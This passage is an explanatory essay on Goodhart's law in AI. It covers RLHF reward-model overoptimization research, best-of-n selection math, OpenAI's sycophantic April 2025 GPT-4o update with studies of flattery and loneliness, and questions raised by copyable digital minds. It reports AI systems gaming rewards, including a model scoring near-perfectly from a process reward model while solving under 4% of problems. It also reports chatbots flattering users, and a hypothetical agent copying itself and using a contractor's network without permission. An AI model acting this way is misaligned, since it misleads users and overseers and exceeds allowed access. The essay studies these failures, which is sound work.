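As RLHF continues, the policy's score keeps rising while the quality of its responses levels off or falls. Researchers call this overoptimization. It is usually a case of extremal Goodhart, because the policy increasingly produces responses unlike any that people labelled. Overoptimized models are sometimes released to the public. For example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because the model flattered users.

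To measure overoptimization, researchers need to know the true quality of each response. Human judgement is expensive, so they often use a large "gold" reward model instead. They label the training examples with the gold model, train a smaller reward model on those labels, and train the policy against the smaller model. They can then compare the two models' scores at every stage.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used this set-up to isolate the effect of the shift in responses, drawing prompts from the same source throughout. They first showed that even unlimited labels on the original policy's responses can't solve the problem. A reward model that is too simple to fit human preferences everywhere will fit them best on the kind of responses it was trained on, and once the policy has changed, a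 different fit would be better.

Their remedy reuses the old labels but counts them differently. If the current policy *π* is more likely than the original policy *π₁* to write responses *a* and *b*, the comparison between them gets more weight:

*w = π(a) π(b) / (π₁(a) π₁(b))*

The corrected training method trains the policy in three stages and refits the reward model with new weights between stages. On a summarization task, the gold model rated a small language model's summaries above reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary training and 73.6% after corrected training. For a model nearly three times the size, the figure rose from 47.3% to 75.4%. On a chatbot task, the gains were only three or four percentage points.

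Much of this improvement came from a change to the reference policy rather than from a better proxy. Training penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference, and Ackermann and colleagues moved the reference forward at each stage. In a single-run test, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so about two-thirds of the gain came with the original reward model still in place. They also brought the weights much closer together by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million to one into about 1.014 to one, though ratios between whole responses can be far more extreme.

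Fresh labels are a more direct remedy. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used the gold model to label the current policy's responses in each of four rounds and retrained the reward model each time. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, most of all when the reward model was trained on all the labels collected so far. But the gains faded after three rounds, and every design they tried still showed some overoptimization after four. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early mistakes. Restarting from the original policy was safer but left less room for improvement.

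A reward model that looks accurate can still train a bad policy. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses a common idealization in which the optimized policy multiplies the original probability of each response by *e^(r/β)*, where *r* is the response's score and a smaller *β* means stronger optimization. Suppose the reward model overrates one response by 2. At *β* = 2, the mistake makes that response about 2.7 times as likely, relative to the others, as it should be. At *β* = 0.5, the factor is about 55. Under strong optimization, a mistake too rare to affect a test on ordinary responses can therefore dominate the policy's behaviour.

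*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives an upper limit on the damage, based on the reward model's error on familiar data and how far the policy has moved away from that data. Moving away amplifies the error, so each step raises the limit more when the reward model is less accurate. The four-way comparison is meant to detect this kind of interaction. Actual damage may be much smaller than the limit.

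Agnihotri and Kapoor found hardly any of the damage when they trained a small language model on mathematics problems. They used a judge that gives a probability that the answer is correct, after adjusting those probabilities on about a thousand labelled examples. Over 100 training steps, the judge's probabilities showed no sign of diverging from actual correctness. The judge's calibration error on the policy's own responses was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the same underlying model when they read its probabilities in the usual way. The policy's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% it reached when they trained it with the answer key.

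The judge did worse when the problems changed. On 1,758 problems that the original policy mostly failed, its average estimate of the chance of a correct answer was 28%, when the true figure was 17%. Here, unfamiliarly difficult prompts did more visible harm than optimized responses, the reverse of what LeVine's table might suggest. Some of the overconfidence comes from selecting problems by their failure rate, which lowers the true accuracy for reasons the judge may be unable to detect. The study tested a product of its authors' own company and applied only mild optimization pressure, training a policy far smaller than the judge for 100 steps.

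### Process reward models and reasoning models

Some reward models grade each step of a solution instead of the solution as a whole. These process reward models can remain reliable on new questions even under fairly strong optimization. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) tested one on 224 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, using it to choose the best of 100 solutions to each. It picked better solutions than a majority vote or a reward model trained only on final answers.

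New kinds of solution have caused more trouble. If someone asks an ordinary mathematical language model for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on up to − 100, it groups the numbers into 50 pairs worth −1 each and gives the answer, −50, in a few lines. A reasoning model, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, may write hundreds of words before giving the same answer, including expressions of doubt, checks on shorter sums and a search for alternative methods.

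In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) applied one leading process reward model to four standard language models for mathematics and three reasoning models. At each step the language model proposed five continuations, and the reward model chose the highest-scoring one. The standard models improved in all 12 comparisons across three benchmarks, with Mathstral-7B rising from 40% to 54.6% on a set of 500 problems. The reasoning models did worse in eight of nine comparisons, and Qwen3-8B fell from 34% to 29.8% on one benchmark.

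In the ninth comparison, a reasoning model rose from 24% to 41.5% on olympiad problems, the largest percentage-point gain in the results. Yet according to the paper's summary, the reward model consistently failed to help reasoning models. Several of the declines are only a point or two and could be chance. The firmer finding is that the reward model reliably helped one kind of model but mostly did not help reasoning models.

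Dontsov and colleagues looked for an explanation in the reward model's internal features. They isolated 50 that respond mainly to reasoning models' text, and 40 of these track spacing, punctuation and unusual characters instead of mathematics. They concluded that the reward model's scores reflected style. This is plausible but not proven, because they selected features that distinguish the two kinds of text, and formatting is an obvious difference between them. They did not test whether switching the features off improved the scores.

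Developers trained the reasoning models for other purposes, not to raise this reward model's scores, so the new style came from outside, much as generated cover letters reached employers. Choosing among five continuations is also a weak search. The case is therefore mainly one of exogenous novelty, even though it involves unfamiliar responses. Choosing among two continuations instead of five would probably have reduced the harm, but only by giving the reward model less influence. Restoring the help that standard models received would require training a reward model on the new kind of text.

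Strong optimization can cause the same type of proxy to fail even without a new kind of model. *Reward Under Attack* trained a model to maximize the grades given by a process reward model. The trained model earned nearly perfect grades while getting less than 4% of the mathematics right.

### Choosing the best of *n*

A calculation shows when it is worthwhile to search harder using a flawed score. Suppose, as in regressional Goodhart, that the chooser sees only a proxy *P = V + E*, where *V* is an option's value and *E* is an independent error. Both are normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 1 for *V* and *s* for *E*. The chooser draws *n* options and takes the one with the highest proxy score.

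The proxy's variance is 1 + *s*², so the winning score is on average *m(n)*√(1 + *s*²), where *m(n)* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. Only part of any score reflects value. Among options with a score of *p*, the average value is *p*/(1 + *s*²), because value contributes 1 of the 1 + *s*² units of variance. Multiplying the winning score by this share gives the expected value of the winner:

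*m(n) / √(1 + s²)*

The factor 1/√(1 + *s*²) is also the correlation between the proxy and the value, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, point out. Suppose that *s* is 0.5 in the familiar world and that a new technology raises it to 2. The correlation then falls from 0.89 to 0.45, and the expected values are:

| | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
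|---|---|---|
| Familiar world (*s* = 0.5) | 2.24 | 2.90 |
| Changed world (*s* = 2) | 1.12 | 1.45 |

Novelty halves the value the chooser gains, no matter how many options it searches. Searching ten times as many options still raises that value by 29% in both worlds, so searching less would lower it. But more search is an inefficient substitute for a better proxy, because the chooser would have to consider about two million options instead of 100 to get back to a value of 2.24 in the changed world.

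In the changed world, the highest-scoring of 1,000 options has an average proxy score of 7.25 but an average value of only 1.45, because four-fifths of the score is error. More optimization can make people better off even as the result falls further short of what a perfect proxy would have found. That shortfall grows from 1.39 with 100 options to 1.79 with 1,000, so someone using the four-way comparison might wrongly blame the search. Anyone deciding about restraint should compare the value they actually get, not the shortfall.

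### Thin and heavy tails

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) classifies what can happen as a chooser keeps raising the proxy. With no Goodhart effect, the proxy stays informative among top-scoring options and the goal reaches its maximum. In the benign case, which includes the calculation above, the correlation between proxy and goal among those options falls to zero, but the goal still reaches its maximum. In the weak case the goal levels off below its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum.

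Normally distributed error is benign because the normal distribution has thin tails, so extreme errors quickly become rare. Of the errors that exceed four standard deviations, fewer than 1% exceed five. The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that an enormous error is so improbable that a very high score most likely combines high value with high error. If errors have a heavy tail, a much larger error is only a little less likely than a large one. A very high score then comes almost entirely from error, and the value behind it is no better than average.

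A made-up example shows how this reverses the advice. The world is still the familiar one, with *s* = 0.5, but one option in a thousand has a glitch that adds 100 to its score, whatever its value. Among 100 options there is probably no glitch, and the winner's expected value is 2.03, a little less than before. Among 1,000 options there is a 63% chance of at least one glitch, and a glitched option always wins. The winner's expected value drops to 1.22, so the chooser would have done better to stop at 100 options.

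El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved results of this kind for errors that follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. When the goal has an upper limit, selecting harder on the proxy first improves the goal and then returns it to the level a random choice would give. They infer that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 may be safe only for choosing the top 14% of options, and that choosing the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. Even a correlation as high as 0.99 can be inadequate because it mainly describes the bulk of the options, while a strong optimizer selects from the few at the extreme.

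If the error is independent of the value, hard selection does no worse on average than picking at random. This no longer holds if bad options tend to have larger errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the value averages 1 and can't go below 0, and the heavy-tailed error tends to be largest when the value is low. As the required score rises, the average value of the selected options falls towards zero, which is the strong form of Goodhart's law. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. If the required score is ten times the smallest possible error, the average is roughly 0.01 with one tail and 0.001 with a somewhat lighter one. The usual advice to worry most about the heaviest tails can therefore be wrong when error depends on value.

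Optimizing a proxy can reduce value even when the error has thin tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi's result for normal distributions assumes that the goal varies more than the error does. If *s* = 2 again, but error and value have a correlation of −0.75, the proxy overrates the worst options most. The option with the highest proxy score out of 100 then has an expected value of −0.89, and the highest out of 1,000 has −1.15, both worse than a random pick. Flattery might produce a pattern like this if the least honest answers are also the most pleasing.

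Novelty can thus enlarge a proxy's error, so that searching harder still adds value, or it can change the error's tail or its relation to value, so that searching harder may be disastrous. Past experience is a poor guide to which has happened, since extreme cases are rare in any familiar range. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance and that developers should therefore limit how hard they optimize general-purpose AI. In the invented examples, stopping at 100 options gives up 0.33 units of value if the error is only large and avoids a loss of 0.81 if there are glitches. These figures favour a limit unless the glitches are unlikely, but different numbers could easily reverse this conclusion.

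### Limits of the comparison with civilization

These experiments and calculations all assume a right answer to compare the proxy with. In the experiments, the gold model or answer key stays the same throughout, and in the calculation every option has a definite value that the chooser can't see. After the ventilator was introduced, doctors had no such fixed answer to whether a patient was dead. A new technology can unsettle what people value as well as how well they measure it, and no value of *s* in the calculation represents the first effect.

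Developers can also discard a bad policy and start again, which was the safest choice in Wolf's experiment. They can ask for new labels because a person can still read two unfamiliar summaries and say which is better. But a steward might make changes that people can't reverse, or that nobody understands well enough to judge.

The calculation assumes selection from a fixed list, which is a simplification even for language models. Reinforcement learning changes a policy gradually and can favour some mistakes over others for reasons unrelated to their scores. In a civilization, new technology would also add options to the list, including good ones, while in the calculation only the error changes.

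A steward would probably also lack the separation between prompts and responses that makes reward models useful for telling the two causes apart, because its decisions would help determine the situations it faced next. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a small version of this with a recommendation system whose suggestions change what its user wants. They scored 100,000 versions of the system with a measure that underestimated how addictive the content was. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction, but the version it ranked highest scored 986 on real satisfaction, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

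## Companion chatbots and the flattering GPT-4o update

People can't directly observe whether someone cares about them, so they rely on signs such as attention, patience and agreement. These value proxies used to be fairly reliable because they were scarce. Listening to a friend's troubles takes time, and most people will listen to the same complaint only so many times. A friend's agreement was a sign of care because the friend could also have disagreed.

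Chatbots now produce all three signs with almost no effort. In CBS News' *More teens say they're using AI for friendship*, Ganesh Nair, an 18-year-old from Arkansas, says AI "never gets bored with you" and that you are always right when you talk to it. KIRO 7's *Young people turn to AI to be ‘their real, unfiltered selves’* quotes a 24-year-old man who went back to using AI because people had grown tired of hearing him complain about the same thing.

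Companion chatbots involve both new technology and extreme optimization. Software that will listen at any hour is new, and it would be patient even if its developers ignored whether users liked it. But developers also train chatbots on users' approval, which rewards agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI mistakenly increased the influence of user approval on GPT-4o and reversed the change within days, so the episode is a rough test of restraint in optimizing for approval.

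### The April 2025 update

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of good answers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

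OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

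Suppose, for example, that a frank answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 7.2 to 6.6. If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4. Changing the signals' weights is enough to increase the pressure on approval, even if training searches no harder than before.

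Earlier versions of GPT-4o already flattered users, and training for the update made this ordinary failing more common. OpenAI was not searching for whatever people find irresistible. This fits Wahi's point that an optimizer can exploit a proxy's errors among familiar options. User approval is often a reasonable proxy, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. However, people rate an answer right after reading it, before they know whether the advice was any good. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

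Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, and the results looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though nobody had asked them to look for flattery. OpenAI released the update because it gave the users' ratings more weight than the testers' unease.

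The A/B tests were a poor check because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just begun to give more weight to the same kind of data. A model that has learned to win approval will probably do well on a test of approval, even if its advice is bad. The testers' judgement was more useful because it did not depend on those ratings.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The restored model was more balanced, but it had also been trained on approval, since OpenAI describes feedback from the buttons as a normal part of how it teaches its models.

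The company said it would test for sycophancy before future releases, let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, and weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy than an immediate thumbs-up, but someone who depends on a chatbot might be satisfied with it for years.

### Users' attachment to GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Paying customers objected, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that the model returned only for paying subscribers and that some people had become attached to it. In its later retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move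 creative work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

The flattering update is unlikely to explain this attachment, because it had been available for only about five days, more than three months earlier. GPT-4o itself had been in ChatGPT since May 2024. Its ordinary agreeableness may have contributed, but habit may have too, since people also protest when companies withdraw software that does not flatter them.

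The protest also shows how pressure to please users can return after a developer reduces it in training. OpenAI says the feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendly style and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. A chatbot can be warm without flattering, but when users can set its tone, the developer no longer fully controls how agreeable it is.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This figure understates demand, because only paying subscribers could select a model, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million that month. 0.1% of them would be 900,000 people, though the number is smaller if OpenAI was counting daily users.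 Software developers kept access to GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

### Loneliness and dependence

A month before the flattering update, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a randomized trial of GPT-4o, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4 and emotional dependence on the chatbot from 1 to 5.

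| Comparison | Assigned at random? | Loneliness | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | Yes | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | Yes | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Personal instead of open-ended conversation | Yes | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| More time per day | No | +0.03 | +0.10 |

The last row is a slope, so its size isn't comparable with the others. People who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent, and spent less time with other people. This result best fits the worry about companion chatbots, but it is the only one in the table that isn't based on random assignment. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely participants were at the start, so the result doesn't just reflect lonely people using chatbots more. But someone who went through a break-up during the trial might have become lonelier and used the chatbot more as a result.

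The differences in the first three rows are small, and they may be distorted because the figures adjust for time spent with the chatbot. Adjusting for something that the treatment changed can distort a randomized comparison, and the conditions did affect time spent. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text.

People who used the engaging voice were less dependent than those who typed, which counts against the idea that stronger signs of care always create more dependence. However, the text version gave slightly more empathetic responses, which complicates the comparison. After four weeks, participants overall were slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could account for both changes.

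Much larger surveys have found the same association between AI companionship and loneliness. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a survey of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. In the survey, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Gault reports more than 16,000 participants, but Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) gives the exact figure as 15,925. Gallup did not select participants at random in 14 of the countries, so the percentages may not hold for young people in general.

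Estimates also depend on what counts as companionship. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27% of US adults use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, but that figure includes people who use it for amusement. In the Rithm Project survey that KIRO 7 describes, only 15% of Americans aged 13 to 24 had companion-like relationships with AI characters.

After adjusting for other factors, Gallup found that young people who used AI as a companion had about 70% higher odds of reporting high loneliness, according to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais*. This is a smaller difference than a 70% increase in the share of people who are lonely. If 25% of the other young people were very lonely, about 36% of companion users would be. The researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something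 else explains the link.

### Flattery and users' judgement

The evidence on how flattery affects people's judgement is better, because researchers can randomly assign people to a more or less flattering chatbot. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first measured how common flattery is. It used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be at fault. On average, 51% of responses from 11 AI models stated that the poster was not at fault.

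This makes a chatbot's agreement weak evidence that the user is right. Suppose someone is right in half of their quarrels, and a friend sides with them in 90% of the quarrels where they are right and 20% of those where they are wrong. The friend's support then raises the chance that they are right from 50% to 82%. If the second figure were 51% instead of 20%, the friend's support would raise the chance only to 64%.

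Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did, and the other was less agreeable. People who talked to the more flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends, such as by apologizing. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The study measured what people said they would do, not whether they apologized. It also compared two chatbots, so it can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

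Conlon and Schwardmann did include a group without a chatbot, and their results are more encouraging. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and asked which way each person was leaning. Some people then decided alone, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, and some talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Even so, talking to this chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings, and the gap between those leaning in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. It also improved accuracy in tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen.

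Extra flattery weakened this benefit but did not leave people more polarized than those who decided alone. So in both experiments, flattery pushed people towards what they already thought. Conlon and Schwardmann add that the information in a chatbot's advice can outweigh the flattery, at least in economic decisions. It is less clear whether this holds for a quarrel with a sister, because the chatbot gets only one side's account.

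Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, which seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' results. But Cheng and colleagues compared a frank chatbot with one about as flattering as commercial models, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical chatbot with a much more flattering one. People may like a moderate amount of flattery. If so, market pressure would limit flattery, but at a level that still affects people's judgement. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained the model was obsequious after the April update, which fits this explanation, though the favourable A/B tests fit it less well.

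Users can't always protect themselves by watching for flattery. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) had novices solve problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and found that the vast majority could not tell the two styles apart. They rated both as highly helpful and reliable.

### The rollback as a test of restraint

When OpenAI withdrew the update, it reduced how strongly the model was optimized for users' approval, while the technology and its users stayed almost the same. Flattery apparently fell, since OpenAI says the restored model gave more balanced responses. But its accounts include no measurements of the change or of any effect on users' well-being. The rollback also reversed the update's other changes, so the thumbs-up signal may not have caused all the flattery. The new system prompt had already removed some of it before the rollback.

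Commercial chatbots were still quite sycophantic in both experiments. This can't all be attributed to the technology, because developers still trained their models on people's preferences, and the rollback only returned one model to an earlier level of optimization pressure. Stronger restraint might have reduced flattery further.

No choice of reward signals would have made the chatbot less patient or less available. A frank chatbot could still answer at three in the morning and listen to the same complaint for the hundredth time. If chatbots make people lonelier by replacing friends, training them to be frank might not help. It could even make the problem worse, because a frank chatbot gives better advice and so might be a better substitute.

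Whether this substitution is a loss depends on what people wanted from attention. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some ChatGPT users valued its validation as emotional support during difficult times, while others complained that its feedback was meaningless because it would validate any position. Software may comfort someone on a bad night, but it can't fulfill a wish to matter to another person, however attentive it seems. People had less reason to separate these wishes when attention came only from other people, much as doctors had little reason to separate the meanings of "dead" before the ventilator was invented.

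A better test would randomly assign people to use a frank chatbot, a flattering one or none for several months, and measure their loneliness and friendships. Conlon and Schwardmann's design is similar but covers only single decisions. Fang and colleagues' trial lasted four weeks but did not vary flattery on its own.

Meanwhile, people can give more weight to signs of care that software can't easily produce, such as a friend giving up a Saturday to help someone move house. Employers did something similar when they turned from cover letters to work records. In the Gallup survey, as reported by Pplware, the share of young people reporting high loneliness fell from 32% to 21% as the quality of their in-person friendships rose, but stayed at about 33% regardless of the quality of their online-only friendships. This is also only a correlation, and loneliness may lead people to rate their friends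 less highly.

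## Minds that can be copied

Chatbots changed what attention and agreement are evidence of. Minds that run on computers could also force us to change how we count people. A digital mind's owner could copy it exactly, pause it for a year without its noticing, restore it from a backup, or edit its memories and wishes. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, add that with enough hardware it could probably think at least thousands of times faster than a human. Anyone who deleted such a mind could immediately replace it with a copy of the newest edition, whereas human parents wait nine months for a baby.

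This argument is about digital minds, which *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) calls largely hypothetical. The paper holds that current AI systems are moral patients (beings whose interests matter for their own sake) only if most mainstream theories are wrong or apply to them in a non-obvious way.

Wired (2026) reported in August that Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee had banned legal personhood for AI, and that state lawmakers had introduced 23 bills on AI's legal rights since 2022. Tennessee's law excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and machines of any type from the word "person", according to FastDemocracy. In late 2026 AI companies disagreed about the moral status of AI. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has said that it is "highly uncertain" about the moral status of its models. *Can AI 'feel' pain* (Singh, 2026) reports that the company prohibited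 sustained and needless cruelty towards them from 12 November. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, maintains that current AIs are not conscious and that building conscious ones would be reckless (*If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Beyond this dispute over whether an AI could be a person at all, copying raises the question of how many people there would be.

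### Votes and welfare payments

A headcount is a value proxy. Democracies give each adult one vote partly to weigh everyone's interests equally, and partly because majority support is some evidence that a choice is good when voters decide independently. Both reasons depend on voters being separate people whom nobody can produce quickly. A parent who wants to add a vote for their party has to raise a child for 18 years, and the child may not support that party.

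Suppose a country has a million human voters and one digital citizen, and the number of digital citizens doubles every day. After 20 days there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 of them, enough to outvote all the humans. Suppose also that the state divides a fixed budget of $20 billion a year equally among its citizens.

| Day | Copies | Copies' share of the vote | Yearly payment per citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
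| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% | $20,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | $19,980 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3.2% | $19,365 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 51.2% | $9,763 |
| 22 | 4,194,304 | 80.7% | $3,850 |

Copies need hardware, so the doubling would stop when computers ran out or became too expensive. But whoever could afford the most computers would then control the most votes, and a copy might need to run only for the few minutes it takes to vote. *Is AI conscious* (2026) reports that Jeff Sebo of New York University, who supports AI welfare, warns that rights for AI could let companies consolidate political and economic power. The million votes would also be barely better evidence than one vote, because copies less than three weeks old would share nearly all their experience and make the same mistakes.

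If a human needs $5,000 a year to survive, the payment is too small from day 22. Shulman and Bostrom expect any equal stipend to become too small for humans, because it would have to fall towards the amount a digital mind needs. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that fair payments needn't be equal. Many countries pay disabled people extra because they need more, and few people call this discrimination against everyone else, so a state could pay humans more for the same reason.

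The reply is right about fairness, but in this example it helps the humans for only one more week. Suppose each copy needs $50 a year to keep running. If the state pays each copy that amount and each human $5,000, the budget can support 300 million copies, but by day 29 there are 537 million. A fixed budget can't guarantee everyone a minimum, however it is divided, while the number of recipients keeps doubling.

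### One person becoming two

Promises, punishment and survival depend on each person having at most one future self. *Algorithmic Idealism II* (2025) summarizes how the philosopher Derek Parfit questioned this assumption with cases in which one person becomes two. Suppose Anna is a digital mind and someone moves her to another computer. Her memories, plans and character continue, so she seems to have survived.

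Now suppose that someone moves her to two computers at once. The two resulting minds have equally good claims to be Anna. They can't both be her, because then they would be the same person, and there are two of them. Yet it would be strange to say that Anna has died, since the only change is that a successful move has happened twice. Parfit concluded that psychological continuity, rather than identity, is what matters in survival. This continuity consists of links of memory, intention and character, which can connect one person to several successors.

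In ordinary life, being the same person is a reliable proxy for whatever makes it fair to hold someone to a promise. After Anna splits into two successors, we can no longer use it to decide who is bound by her promises. If she had borrowed $1,000, a court could let the lender collect from either successor, as courts already do with business partners. But if she had promised to marry someone, nobody could divide that promise between them.

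Criminal responsibility is harder to assign. If Anna committed fraud before the split, both successors remember planning it. In their later *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) compare related copies with the earlier and later stages of one human life. They suggest that copies could share responsibility, because we punish people for what they did years ago, and two recent copies may resemble each other more than a person resembles their younger self. But if there were a million copies, a court that followed this reasoning would imprison a million minds for one fraud. And if one copy commits the fraud after the split, the others are innocent, however likely they were to do the same.

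Punishment would also deter less if a group of copies were willing to sacrifice some of its members. Bostrom and Shulman suggest aiming penalties at the group's goals instead, or at whoever created it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) develops a similar approach for AI agents, conscious or not. It opens with a story in which an agent makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up someone's internet connection and works with other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the rest admits to authorizing this, so a penalty could fall on the wrong agent and fail to deter the one responsible.

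The proposed remedy replaces the failed proxy with one that people can still check, a registered company that humans own and AIs run. The company can perform legal acts only by presenting a secure digital certificate. A court could take its money without deciding how many minds were running it.

It may be impossible to count minds directly, even in today's language models. One conversation can run on chips in several places, and one model takes part in many conversations at once. *Where is the Mind* (2026) uses the term "individuation problem" for the question of which of these processes belong to the same mind. It leaves open the possibility that a single model hosts several minds, of more than one kind.

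The disagreement is sharpest over deletion. Suppose someone copies Anna, has the copy work for three hours and then deletes it, while the original carries on. Perhaps Anna has only missed out on three hours of memories, or perhaps someone who could see death coming has died. The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a book about copied minds, leans towards the first view. Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, quotes his suggestion that deleting a copy made a few hours ago is usually "a rather small loss", but the reviewer questions this. *When Should We Protect AI* (2026) treats each running instance as a separate subject, which favours the second view. Parfit's argument supports Hanson when the copy is very recent, because nearly everything that matters continues in the original. It supports him less as the copy acquires memories and friendships that exist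 nowhere else.

A government couldn't solve all of these problems by ruling that copies are one person. The ruling would stop Anna from multiplying her vote, but it would also suggest that someone could delete all but one of a million copies without killing anybody. People have used "one person" for several purposes, such as counting voters and counting deaths, without needing to separate them, just as they used "dead" before the ventilator.

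### The claims of mass-produced minds

Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could have much stronger claims to resources than humans do. They call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and they list nine ways in which digital minds might qualify. These include being designed for efficient happiness, reproducing quickly, needing few resources and running at high speed. For example, if the energy that supports one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life. A simple utilitarian would then give all the resources to the digital minds.

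Minds that can copy themselves would also be a problem for people who aren't utilitarians. Many of these people accept that citizens should have equal political rights, that welfare payments shouldn't discriminate, and that people should be free to have children. Shulman and Bostrom point out that applying all three principles to such minds would give them control of the government and its budget. Humans would have to give up at least one of the principles or accept whatever the new majority decided.

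According to the forum critique, Shulman and Bostrom confuse two ways of outweighing humans. An individual outweighs a human if it gets more well-being from the same resources, while a group can outweigh humans just by being larger. A country of 100 million people contains more well-being than a country of one million, but an extra loaf of bread doesn't do more good there. Fast reproduction therefore doesn't make anyone a super-beneficiary, even though Shulman and Bostrom list it first.

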